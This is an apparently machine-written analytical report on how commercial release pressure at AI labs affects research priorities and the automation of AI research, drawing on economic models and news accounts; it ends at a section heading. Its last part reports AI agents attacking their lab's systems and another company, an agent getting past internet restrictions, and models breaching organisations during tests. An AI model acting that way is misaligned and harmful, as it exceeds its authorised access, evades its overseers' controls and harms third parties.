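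These numbers are invented, but Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, found a similar effect in cancer drugs. In the United States, a company usually has to show that a cancer drug improves survival before it can sell it. A trial can show this quickly in late-stage patients, but it can take ten years or more in early-stage patients. Companies also tend to patent a drug soon after inventing it, so a long trial uses up years of protection from competitors. Even a company that is happy to wait for its profits therefore has a reason to avoid drugs for early-stage patients.

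Companies do far more research on late-stage cancer than on early-stage cancer, but that alone doesn't show that trial length is the cause. Early-stage cancer might be harder to treat with drugs, or demand might be greater for drugs against the deadliest cancers. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains how Budish and colleagues separated these possibilities. In leukaemia and lymphoma trials, regulators routinely accept a patient's white blood cell count as a "surrogate endpoint", an early sign that predicts survival. Trials for less deadly forms of these cancers therefore don't have to take longer than trials for deadlier ones.

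If trial length was holding back research, the less deadly blood cancers should have benefited more than other cancers with similar survival rates. US data from 1973 to 2003 show this pattern, with survival improving for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but mostly for the deadliest of the other cancers. Budish and colleagues estimate that the missing drugs would have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone.

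A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, claims to contradict this, because companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, which patients often survive for years. But these cancers are common, so drugs for them have many potential customers, and the study compares types of cancer without isolating the effect of trial length.

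A discovery loses value to an AI lab as rivals progress, much as a drug loses value to its maker as its patent runs down. The closest thing to a surrogate endpoint in AI is a small training run that reliably predicts whether an idea will work at full scale. If labs behave like drug companies, they should be much more willing to fund an idea that takes a long time to develop when such a test exists.

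### What racing does to quality

Competition can also change how carefully people work on the projects they choose. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. The database scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

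Hill and Stein estimated the scientific potential of each protein structure from facts researchers would have known beforehand, such as the number of earlier papers on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th, although the difference was only four percentage points because races were uncommon. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

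Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein used structures from federally funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's potential rose, which suggests that racing caused part of the decline. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

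Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, based on about $120,000 per structure. In an earlier paper, *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2023), they found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. So scientists rush even when coming second still brings some reward.

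In this study, competition drew scientists towards the most important questions but made them less careful in answering them. If AI labs respond the same way, they might keep funding ambitious research but repeat fewer experiments before scaling an idea up, and a list of their projects wouldn't show the change.

### Who gets chips at OpenAI

The most detailed account of research priorities inside a lab is a Financial Times investigation, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said those who didn't work on language models were often refused or got too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee said OpenAI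 was somewhat willing to do other kinds of research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". The teams behind OpenAI's image and video models also felt neglected.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, and that researchers were exploring questions beyond any one product in hundreds of projects they had started themselves.

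Both accounts could be accurate. Work on better language models can be long-term and foundational, so Chen's statement doesn't rule out that OpenAI was leaving other research short of resources. The small share of compute spending that goes to final training runs doesn't show how much goes to long-term research, because the rest includes small trials for the next release as well as projects that might take years. Chen also has a reason to present OpenAI's research favorably, since the company has to recruit researchers and reassure investors.

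Jerry Tworek is the best-known researcher to leave over this issue. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and led its work on reasoning models, which take extra time to work through a problem before answering. In January 2026, he told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". His main interest was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power.

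Tworek gave several reasons in a podcast interview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said labs must always look strong to keep their users and justify what they spend on chips. Their teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to work on anything that falls between them. Pay is so high that researchers avoid risks that might get them fired. Only the first reason is directly about release pressure. Rigid teams can develop in any large organisation, and high pay reflects competition for staff more than competition for customers.

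Tworek also has a financial interest in his account. By the end of January, Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium* (2026) reported that investors might put $500 million to $1 billion into his new company. He benefits if they believe that large labs can't do the research he is proposing.

People familiar with the dispute also said that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to Tworek's specific approach and thought the company's existing architecture was more promising. If so, OpenAI may have rejected the project because he expected it to fail, regardless of the release schedule. OpenAI had also supported at least one new direction before, Tworek's earlier work on reasoning, which led to the o1 and o3 models.

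### The code red

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 beat the company's models on independent benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

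This is clear evidence that a rival's release can change a lab's priorities within weeks. But most of what Altman delayed was product work, and Fortune (2025) notes that it included some projects OpenAI was counting on for revenue. The published accounts don't name any long-term research project that lost staff or chips to the code red.

The episode fits another part of the hypothesis better. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman wrote in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena. LM Arena shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and scores the models by which answers they prefer. A team with that goal has a reason to work on improvements that users notice straight away, and post-training is a quick way to make them.

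The pause on Sora became permanent in March 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that OpenAI had decided that month to concentrate on coding tools and business customers, and that Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had warned staff about distraction by "side quests". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) says people in the field see video as important for "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave, so closing the app may also have weakened a line of research. In April, the heads of Sora and of OpenAI's science initiative announced they were leaving (Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026).

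Competition can also push a lab towards slower work. In August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pre-training research, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) presents the closure of side projects as a response to falling behind. Pre-training generally takes longer to produce results than post-training. If frequent releases led OpenAI to neglect pre-training, that supports the hypothesis, but pressure from rivals then gave the company a reason to return to it.

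Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI released several other models during those two years, so if Brockman is right, the company can sustain a project for much longer than one release cycle. However, he was promoting a new product at the time, and a long project to improve language models is less risky than an attempt to replace them. His example is evidence against the claim that labs fund only quick work, but it is weak evidence that they would fund long projects on new architectures.

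### Pressure at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's experience shows that release pressure doesn't automatically favour coding. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers at the lab blamed delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on a failure to prioritise coding. One said that in mid-2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee who worked on training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google acknowledged that its models needed to improve at coding.

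These accounts suggest that commercial pressure led Google to defend its existing products. The simple version of the hypothesis predicts that Google would have favoured coding, which is easy to measure and sells well. A lab's response probably depends on which customers its managers most fear losing.

Google's releases also offer some evidence that price pressure favours smaller, cheaper models. It released three smaller Flash models in July while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and Axios notes that many businesses had become worried about the cost of AI. But Google might have released the Flash models first just because they were ready. A lab also has reasons to make inference cheaper without pressure to cut prices. Halving OpenAI's inference costs during GPT-5's four months as its leading model would have saved about $2 billion, or freed that much computing power for research.

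Google has also restricted what its researchers can publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini and ones with comparisons that made it look bad (ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*).

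These limits show that commercial pressure changed what DeepMind shared, but not that it changed what DeepMind studied. Secrecy could make slow research more attractive to the company. In the earlier example, if keeping interim results private cut the monthly risk of a rival finishing first from 3% to 1%, the two-year project would be worth $62 million instead of $38 million. But researchers who build their reputations on publications might prefer to do that work elsewhere.

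In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. The same month, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that will look for breakthroughs in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't say what prompted the changes, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Three engineers told Nolan that the reorganisation moved DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. Google replied that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

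Departures like these are ambiguous evidence that researchers are losing arguments about long-term research, because people may leave for other reasons. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues had left because they were frustrated at being behind, and others because they wanted shares in a lab that was about to go public.

### Labs founded for slow research

Tworek's company, Core Automation, plans to develop learning methods beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than the transformer. It also aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts the company's first funding round at $100 million and the resulting valuation at $1 billion. In August 2026, the company was seeking up to $500 million more, according to a regulatory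 filing that Axios (2026) cites.

Another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million to build models that learn from far less data. It estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data than current models, and it may abandon gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Decoder reports that the company is concentrating on research before applications.

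These companies show that investors will pay for slow research, so commercial pressure hasn't eliminated it from the industry. Their existence also fits the claim that such research is hard to do inside a large lab. But they have much less money than the large labs. Flapping Airplanes' entire $180 million is less than 0.4% of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. If testing a new architecture properly requires very large training runs, companies with this level of funding won't be able to test the ones the biggest labs choose not to try.

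### Pressure, promise or a shortage of chips

A lab could have at least three reasons to turn down a researcher who wants to replace the transformer. Commercial pressure might make its managers unwilling to wait. They might believe, as Pachocki reportedly does, that improving language models is the better scientific bet. Or the lab might have too few chips to support every project it considers worthwhile.

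These explanations overlap. When a shortage forces managers to reject some projects, commercial pressure could still determine which ones. The scientific case for language models also depends partly on past spending. Tworek says the industry committed to the transformer six years ago and has been scaling it up since. After that much investment, a rival design will look unpromising in early trials even if it could eventually do better.

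The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

| Situation | Commercial pressure | Scientific promise | Shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects look equally promising and need the same chips, but one takes longer | The slower one gets less support | Both get equal support | Both have an equal chance |
| A rival releases a better model | Slow projects lose chips within weeks | Nothing changes unless the release reveals what works | Nothing changes unless the lab needs more chips for customers |
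| A new data centre opens | Most of the new chips go to the next release | The most promising projects get the new chips | Projects that the lab had turned down for lack of chips go ahead |

Researchers could test the first prediction using OpenAI's records of requests for computing credits. Useful records would show how many chips each team asked for and received, how long the team expected its project to take, and how promising reviewers thought the project was before managers considered the release schedule. That rating matters because a reviewer who wants quick results may describe a slow project as bad science.

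OpenAI could use the code red to test the second prediction by comparing its chip allocations in the weeks before and after Google released Gemini 3. The comparison would show whether slow projects lost chips when their own results hadn't changed. The test is imperfect because such a strong model may also have persuaded OpenAI's researchers that existing methods could still produce further gains.

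OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled in 2026, which should help test the third prediction. If a shortage of chips was the main problem, researchers outside the language-model teams should now find it easier to get them. The closure of Sora suggests otherwise, but OpenAI may also have closed it because serving video to customers uses a lot of compute. The Financial Times did its interviews at the beginning of the year, and nobody has published a comparable account since.

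A lab could get better evidence by funding a random selection of the slow proposals it had narrowly rejected and, after a few years, comparing their results with those of the quick projects it had narrowly accepted. If the slow projects produced more per chip, the lab had been undervaluing them, and a shortage of chips couldn't explain why it had preferred the quick ones.

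## Weighing whether commercial pressure speeds up or slows automation

Release pressure may push slow research aside and take chips from experiments, but it also brings in money that pays for research, often a year or more later.

Extra money brings automation closer only if it pays for running agents or for work that makes agents better at research. A lab that doubles its computing power could run twice as many experiments with people still in charge of all of them, which would produce more research without automating more of it.

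### How sales pay for research

OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a "flywheel" in which sales pay for compute and compute improves the models. The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue rose about tenfold from $2 billion. These figures are consistent with a flywheel, but they would look much the same if investors had paid for the chips, which then allowed OpenAI to serve more customers.

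Anthropic's accounts are more informative because they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Training, research and internal use rose from about 54% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 to 71% in the first half of 2026, so a huge increase in sales didn't displace research.

Cunningham and colleagues add this kind of feedback to their model of self-sustaining acceleration, which otherwise holds computing power fixed. The condition now has three parts:

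[ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)]
\+ ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
\+ ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)] > 1

A and C are still algorithmic efficiency and capability. Y is the lab's revenue, T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the inference compute that runs research agents.

The top line is the loop from earlier, in which better models help find better algorithms. In the middle line, better models earn more revenue, which buys training compute and data that can improve the next model even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In the last line, the revenue buys chips for experiments and agents, which then find better algorithms. The model assumes that chips and data build up in proportion to revenue.

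Cunningham and colleagues haven't put numbers on the two revenue terms, but we can illustrate them roughly. OpenAI's revenue has tripled each year, while the leading models have gained about 14 ECI points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point was worth about 8%, and the middle line comes to 0.51 even with data left out. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and the return to research is 1, the bottom line adds 0.34. The top line is 0.19 if the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported applies only to the third of research effort that people supply. The total is 1.04, just over the threshold.

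If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total falls to 0.61. Some of the growth probably comes from customers finding more uses for AI over time. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, though the models may have improved in the meantime.

In both versions, revenue adds more to the total than AI's direct help with research does. But a lab that crossed the threshold this way would still depend on suppliers to deliver more and more chips. Revenue's effect is also slow, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their estimate.

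Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the same feedback across the whole economy. They find two forces that can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress in one field of research can help another, and higher economic output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth in the model unlimited within six years (a "singularity"). Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

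The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, so it can't show whether commercial pressure would bring that about. So far, the feedback runs mainly through the labs' own budgets and seems weak across the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

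### Why investors weaken the link

A lab can spend money on research before it has earned any. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Revenue would have covered less than half of roughly $9.7 billion in spending.

If the amount investors provide is fixed, the effect of sales on a lab's budget is

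ε(budget, revenue) = revenue / (revenue + investors' money)

For Anthropic in 2025, that gives 4.5 / 9.7, or 0.46, so 10% more revenue would have raised the budget by less than 5%.

In practice, investors give a lab more money when they expect it to do well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest reading Y as the lab's whole budget, so that ε(Y, C) includes any extra investment that a better model attracts. Investors may also fund a promising plan, as they did for Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes. Their money makes a lab's research budget depend less on sales and can make it depend more on the lab's apparent progress.

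It isn't clear what investors reward. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes OpenAI presenting its larger supply of chips as a reason to back it. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had won credit for restraint.

Sales now matter more to Anthropic than they did in 2025. Its revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first half of 2026. But the largest labs plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Judging from Anthropic's case, Epoch AI thinks financing probably won't be the first thing to stop compute growth.

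### Two labs with different priorities

Suppose two labs each start with 100 units of compute. Lab A gives 60 units to research and keeps 40 for customers, and its total doubles each year. Lab B gives 40 units to research, but its larger business lets it triple its total each year. Each lab keeps its own split as its compute grows.

| Research compute | Lab A, doubling | Lab B, tripling | Lab B, if it only doubles |
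|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| After one year | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| After two years | 240 | 360 | 160 |

Lab B catches up after one year and leads by 360 to 240 after two. It could grow slightly more slowly and still catch up. Lab A starts with 1.5 times as much research compute, so Lab B would draw level after two years if its total compute grew by a factor of 2.45 each year.

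If both labs double, though, Lab A stays 1.5 times ahead permanently. This could happen if investors gave both labs as much money as they could use, or if neither could buy more chips however much it earned. Serving customers then takes compute away from Lab B's research and brings the lab nothing in return.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer a partial comparison. Epoch AI found that, after each company reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, though Anthropic's rate had slowed to sevenfold since July 2025. Their compute spending grew at much closer rates, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, as you would expect if investors paid for much of OpenAI's compute.

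Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was still "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion OpenAI committed to for 2026. Fast sales growth seems to have helped Anthropic catch up. But most of its compute spending was already going to research, so it isn't really like Lab B.

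### When there aren't enough chips

However much money AI labs have, they can't buy more research compute than exists. In April 2026, Axios reported that the biggest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic has faced this shortage directly. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, describes a deal for capacity at Colossus, a data centre belonging to its rival SpaceX.

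A lab with more revenue can still outbid other buyers for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, when the total was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 12.5%, OpenAI's share could grow eightfold before it was using every AI chip in the world. The labs therefore have room to take chips from other users for a few years, but outbidding one another doesn't increase the industry's research compute.

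Higher demand should eventually lead to more chips and data centres, but local opposition can be an obstacle as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Customers and researchers also compete for the chips a lab already has. An analyst quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that this competition intensifies as AI becomes a business, and wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that research teams get a compute budget in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips constantly busy. Both could be right, because a lab that protects its research budget from daily surges in customer use could still set a smaller one the next quarter.

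Anthropic's accounts give a rough limit on how much compute research loses to serving customers. If the company had stopped serving customers in the first half of 2026 and spent that money on research compute instead, its research compute budget would have grown by about 40%, but it would have lost $16 billion in revenue. Research could lose much more compute at a lab with many free users, such as OpenAI, and a six-month average can hide a severe shortage just after a launch.

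### Cheaper inference

Customers want cheap, fast models, and making models cheaper to run for customers also makes them cheaper to run as research agents. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* describes savings in the models, the serving software and the agent program. OpenAI says Terra, the mid-sized model in the GPT-5.6 family, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price.

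In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the smallest of these models, Luna, scored 41.9% on an internal index of AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI's published prices imply that Luna costs about 80% less per token than GPT-5.5, so a single release made this level of research ability far cheaper, unless Luna needs many more tokens for the same work. Terra scored 56.3%, almost as much as the flagship, Sol, which scored 57.9% and costs twice as much per token.

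Hardware is improving too. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023, which alone would cut the cost of running the same agent by about a third each year. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

More efficient inference may or may not free chips for experiments, depending on how the lab sets its prices. Suppose a lab halves the compute that each customer request needs. If it keeps its price and usage stays the same, half the chips serving customers become available for research. If it halves the price instead, and a 1% price cut raises usage by 1.1%, usage grows by a factor of 2.14 and customers need 7% more chips than before. Strong price competition can therefore raise usage enough to take up the chips that efficiency saved. Axios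 describes this pattern across the market, with costs falling fast and total spending still rising.

Even so, OpenAI seems to have kept much of the benefit. Its "compute margin" is the share of revenue left for everything else, including research, after the cost of running models for paying users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* reported, from an article in The Information, that this margin roughly doubled in a little under two years. AIBars' *OpenAI Achieves 70% Compute Margin Breakthrough Amid Enterprise Expansion Drive* (2025) gives the figures as 35% in January 2024 and 70% in October 2025.

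### Selling the tools that automate research

Coding agents are the clearest case in which a lab's commercial and research interests coincide. They sell well. Cursor, a coding tool built on AI models, reached $2 billion in annualised revenue within three years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. A lab that improves its coding agent to win customers can give it to its own researchers the same day.

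OpenAI's staff have quickly adopted its agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the median user in research was generating 56 times as much output as in November 2025. Usage also rose 32-fold in customer support and 27-fold in engineering, so the increase isn't specific to research. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* notes that all these numbers come from the company that sells the product.

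In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been more than 1%, because the final share can't exceed 100%. A starting share of 0.1% would have grown to 10%, and a starting share of 0.01% to only 1%.

The company's internal use of agent tokens grew only about 22-fold over the same period. This may be because newer models need more compute per token, or because the two figures cover different groups of staff. OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures don't measure research progress. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing a similar surge in spending per researcher, with the median rising from $14 of inference a day in late March to more than $600 by mid-August.

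This growth also leaves fewer chips for research, since a chip running an agent can't run an experiment. OpenAI's willingness to move compute from experiments to agents suggests that its managers think agents are worth the lost experiments. It doesn't show that they would have waited for better agents if the company had no customers. A lab that wanted automated researchers would have built coding agents anyway, though probably with less money and fewer outside testers.

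The benefit of commercial pressure may also be limited to engineering. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one product doing part of the training of another after a fairly vague request, an example of how far automated engineering can go. But customers who buy coding agents mostly want working software, so selling to them gives a lab little reason to teach its agents which research question to ask or when to abandon an approach.

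### Learning from customers

Customers also find failures that a lab's own staff would miss. Suppose an agent has a fault that appears once in a million tasks. A thousand researchers who each give the agent 50 tasks a day would see the fault about once every 20 days. Customers who give it ten million tasks a day would see the fault about ten times a day.

OpenAI says it starts with cautious safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real-world use, and that misuse by customers will help it write new tests. This is evidence that release makes products safer or more convenient. It is less clear whether release makes agents better at research, because few customers train large language models, and a lab's researchers probably learn more about an agent's weaknesses by watching it fail at their own experiments.

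Data is the other possible benefit. Cunningham and colleagues include data bought with revenue in their condition, and note that economic growth also generates more data. They found almost no estimates of how much labs spend on data, so it is hard to say how much customers contribute.

### What launches cost

Before GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI combined human testing with automated attacks on its safeguards. The attacks used compute equivalent to about 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, and an H100 is roughly three times as fast. If OpenAI had 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to two million H100s, its whole fleet could have done this work in about seven minutes.

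Staff time is probably the larger loss. If a lab launched a model every two months and each launch occupied a tenth of its research staff for three weeks, it would lose about 3.5% of its research time. These numbers are invented, because no lab has published real ones. The loss would be greater if launches occupied the few people whose judgement everyone else's projects depended on. Some of the launch testing would be necessary even if the lab never sold the model, because staff would need it before they could safely use a powerful model themselves.

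The larger risk may be that frequent launches keep delaying research on new architectures or continual learning, which fuller automation might require. So far, the evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who left the labs. The damage would also be hard to see for years, because a lab could automate more and more of its existing work while neglecting the methods needed to automate the rest.

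### Using a model before selling it

A lab can use a model to automate research without releasing it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 while the company was still testing it, and their average daily token output rose to more than twice its highest level under GPT-5.5. The newsletter The Rundown AI argues that this head start could compound if the model helps improve its successors, but notes that OpenAI's reports don't measure the advantage. Hyperdimensional expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view.

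The head start needn't be large at any one time. If researchers get a model two months before customers do, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the researchers' agents can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as customers' agents can. By the time customers get that model, the researchers may have the next one. The Rundown AI adds that once a model is public, researchers still have what they've already learned about working with it.

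A lab can also sell a model but keep some of the model's research ability for itself, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Rivals who buy the model then get only part of its help with research.

Release dates are therefore a poor guide to how far automation has gone. If competition makes a lab release a model a month earlier, its own researchers gain little, because they already have it. The lab gets revenue sooner, but it has to use some of its chips to serve customers, and its rivals get access to a better agent. That access could speed up automation across the industry while reducing the lab's lead.

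Keeping a model private has the opposite effects. Research can continue, and the chips that would have served customers are available, but the lab has to pay for everything with money from older products or investors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress still needs more compute, even small obstacles to releasing models will slow revenue and the growth that depends on it. A lab with patient investors could keep its best model private for much longer than one that depends on next quarter's sales.

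The table lists the effects on automation within a lab. "Strength of evidence" refers to evidence of an effect on automated research, which is often harder to show than an effect on sales or costs.

| Channel | Effect on automation | Strength of evidence | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue buys research compute | Speeds it up, after a delay | Fairly strong for Anthropic, weaker for the industry while chips are scarce | Change in research budgets after an unexpected rise or fall in sales |
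| Investors reward good models | Speeds it up, but makes research less dependent on sales | Moderate | Change in the cost and amount of funding after a release |
| Labs sell the coding agents they use | Speeds it up | Strong for internal use, weak for research results | Research gains from improvements made for customers |
| Customers expose failures | Probably speeds it up | Weak | Share of fixes to research agents that came from customer use |
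| Inference gets cheaper | Speeds it up | Strong for falling costs, moderate for research | Cost per research task completed correctly |
| Customers use chips | Slows it down, mostly in the short run | Moderate | Weekly division of chips before and after launches |
| Launches take staff time | Slows it down | Weak | Hours that researchers spend on each launch |
| Quick projects displace slow ones | May slow it down for years | Weak | Results of slow projects funded at random |
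| Labs use models before release | Lets automation advance without sales | Strong that it happens, weak on its size | Date of first internal use and the research gain before release |

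## Checking the pressure against models held back in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI said it had twice stopped training its best models and had cancelled a release, Anthropic said it had paused part of its training, and Meta said it had delayed a model. These cases suggest that release pressure does not override everything else, since if it did, no lab would hold back a model that was nearly ready to sell. They also give some idea of how long a lab is willing to wait, though most of the details come from the labs themselves.

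| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Its agents attacked another company | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Product work and other research | Two weeks | $4–15 million of compute for the investigation |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The attack and a new model's hacking ability | That run and some work on the new model | Smaller runs and tests | Until August 28 | "Great cost", no figure |
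| OpenAI, from September 20 | An agent got past internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use for the best models | Sales and security tests | 11 days | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on honesty and staying within its instructions | An October release | Training from the same base model | Successor released November 17 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models breached three organisations during tests | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Model releases | Several weeks | Unknown |
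| Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Sales of other Muse models | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. They had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The public learned of the pause only after it ended, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18.

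Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on products and other research continued during the pause, which she calls the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller step. The company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the usual tests hadn't caught.

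A second problem came up on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept its safety group's advice on those safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

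OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. If the hold began with the shutdown on July 20, it lasted 39 days. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the larger runs the company held back were for future versions of Astra, so waiting didn't have to delay the commercial release of GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3, less than four weeks after the August warning. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the release but doesn't say by how much.

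Forlini's figure of $4 million to $15 million is an estimate by outside experts, and it covers only the compute used to investigate the attack. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a lab up to $200 million, so lost time may well have cost OpenAI more than the investigation did.

### How the September pause ended

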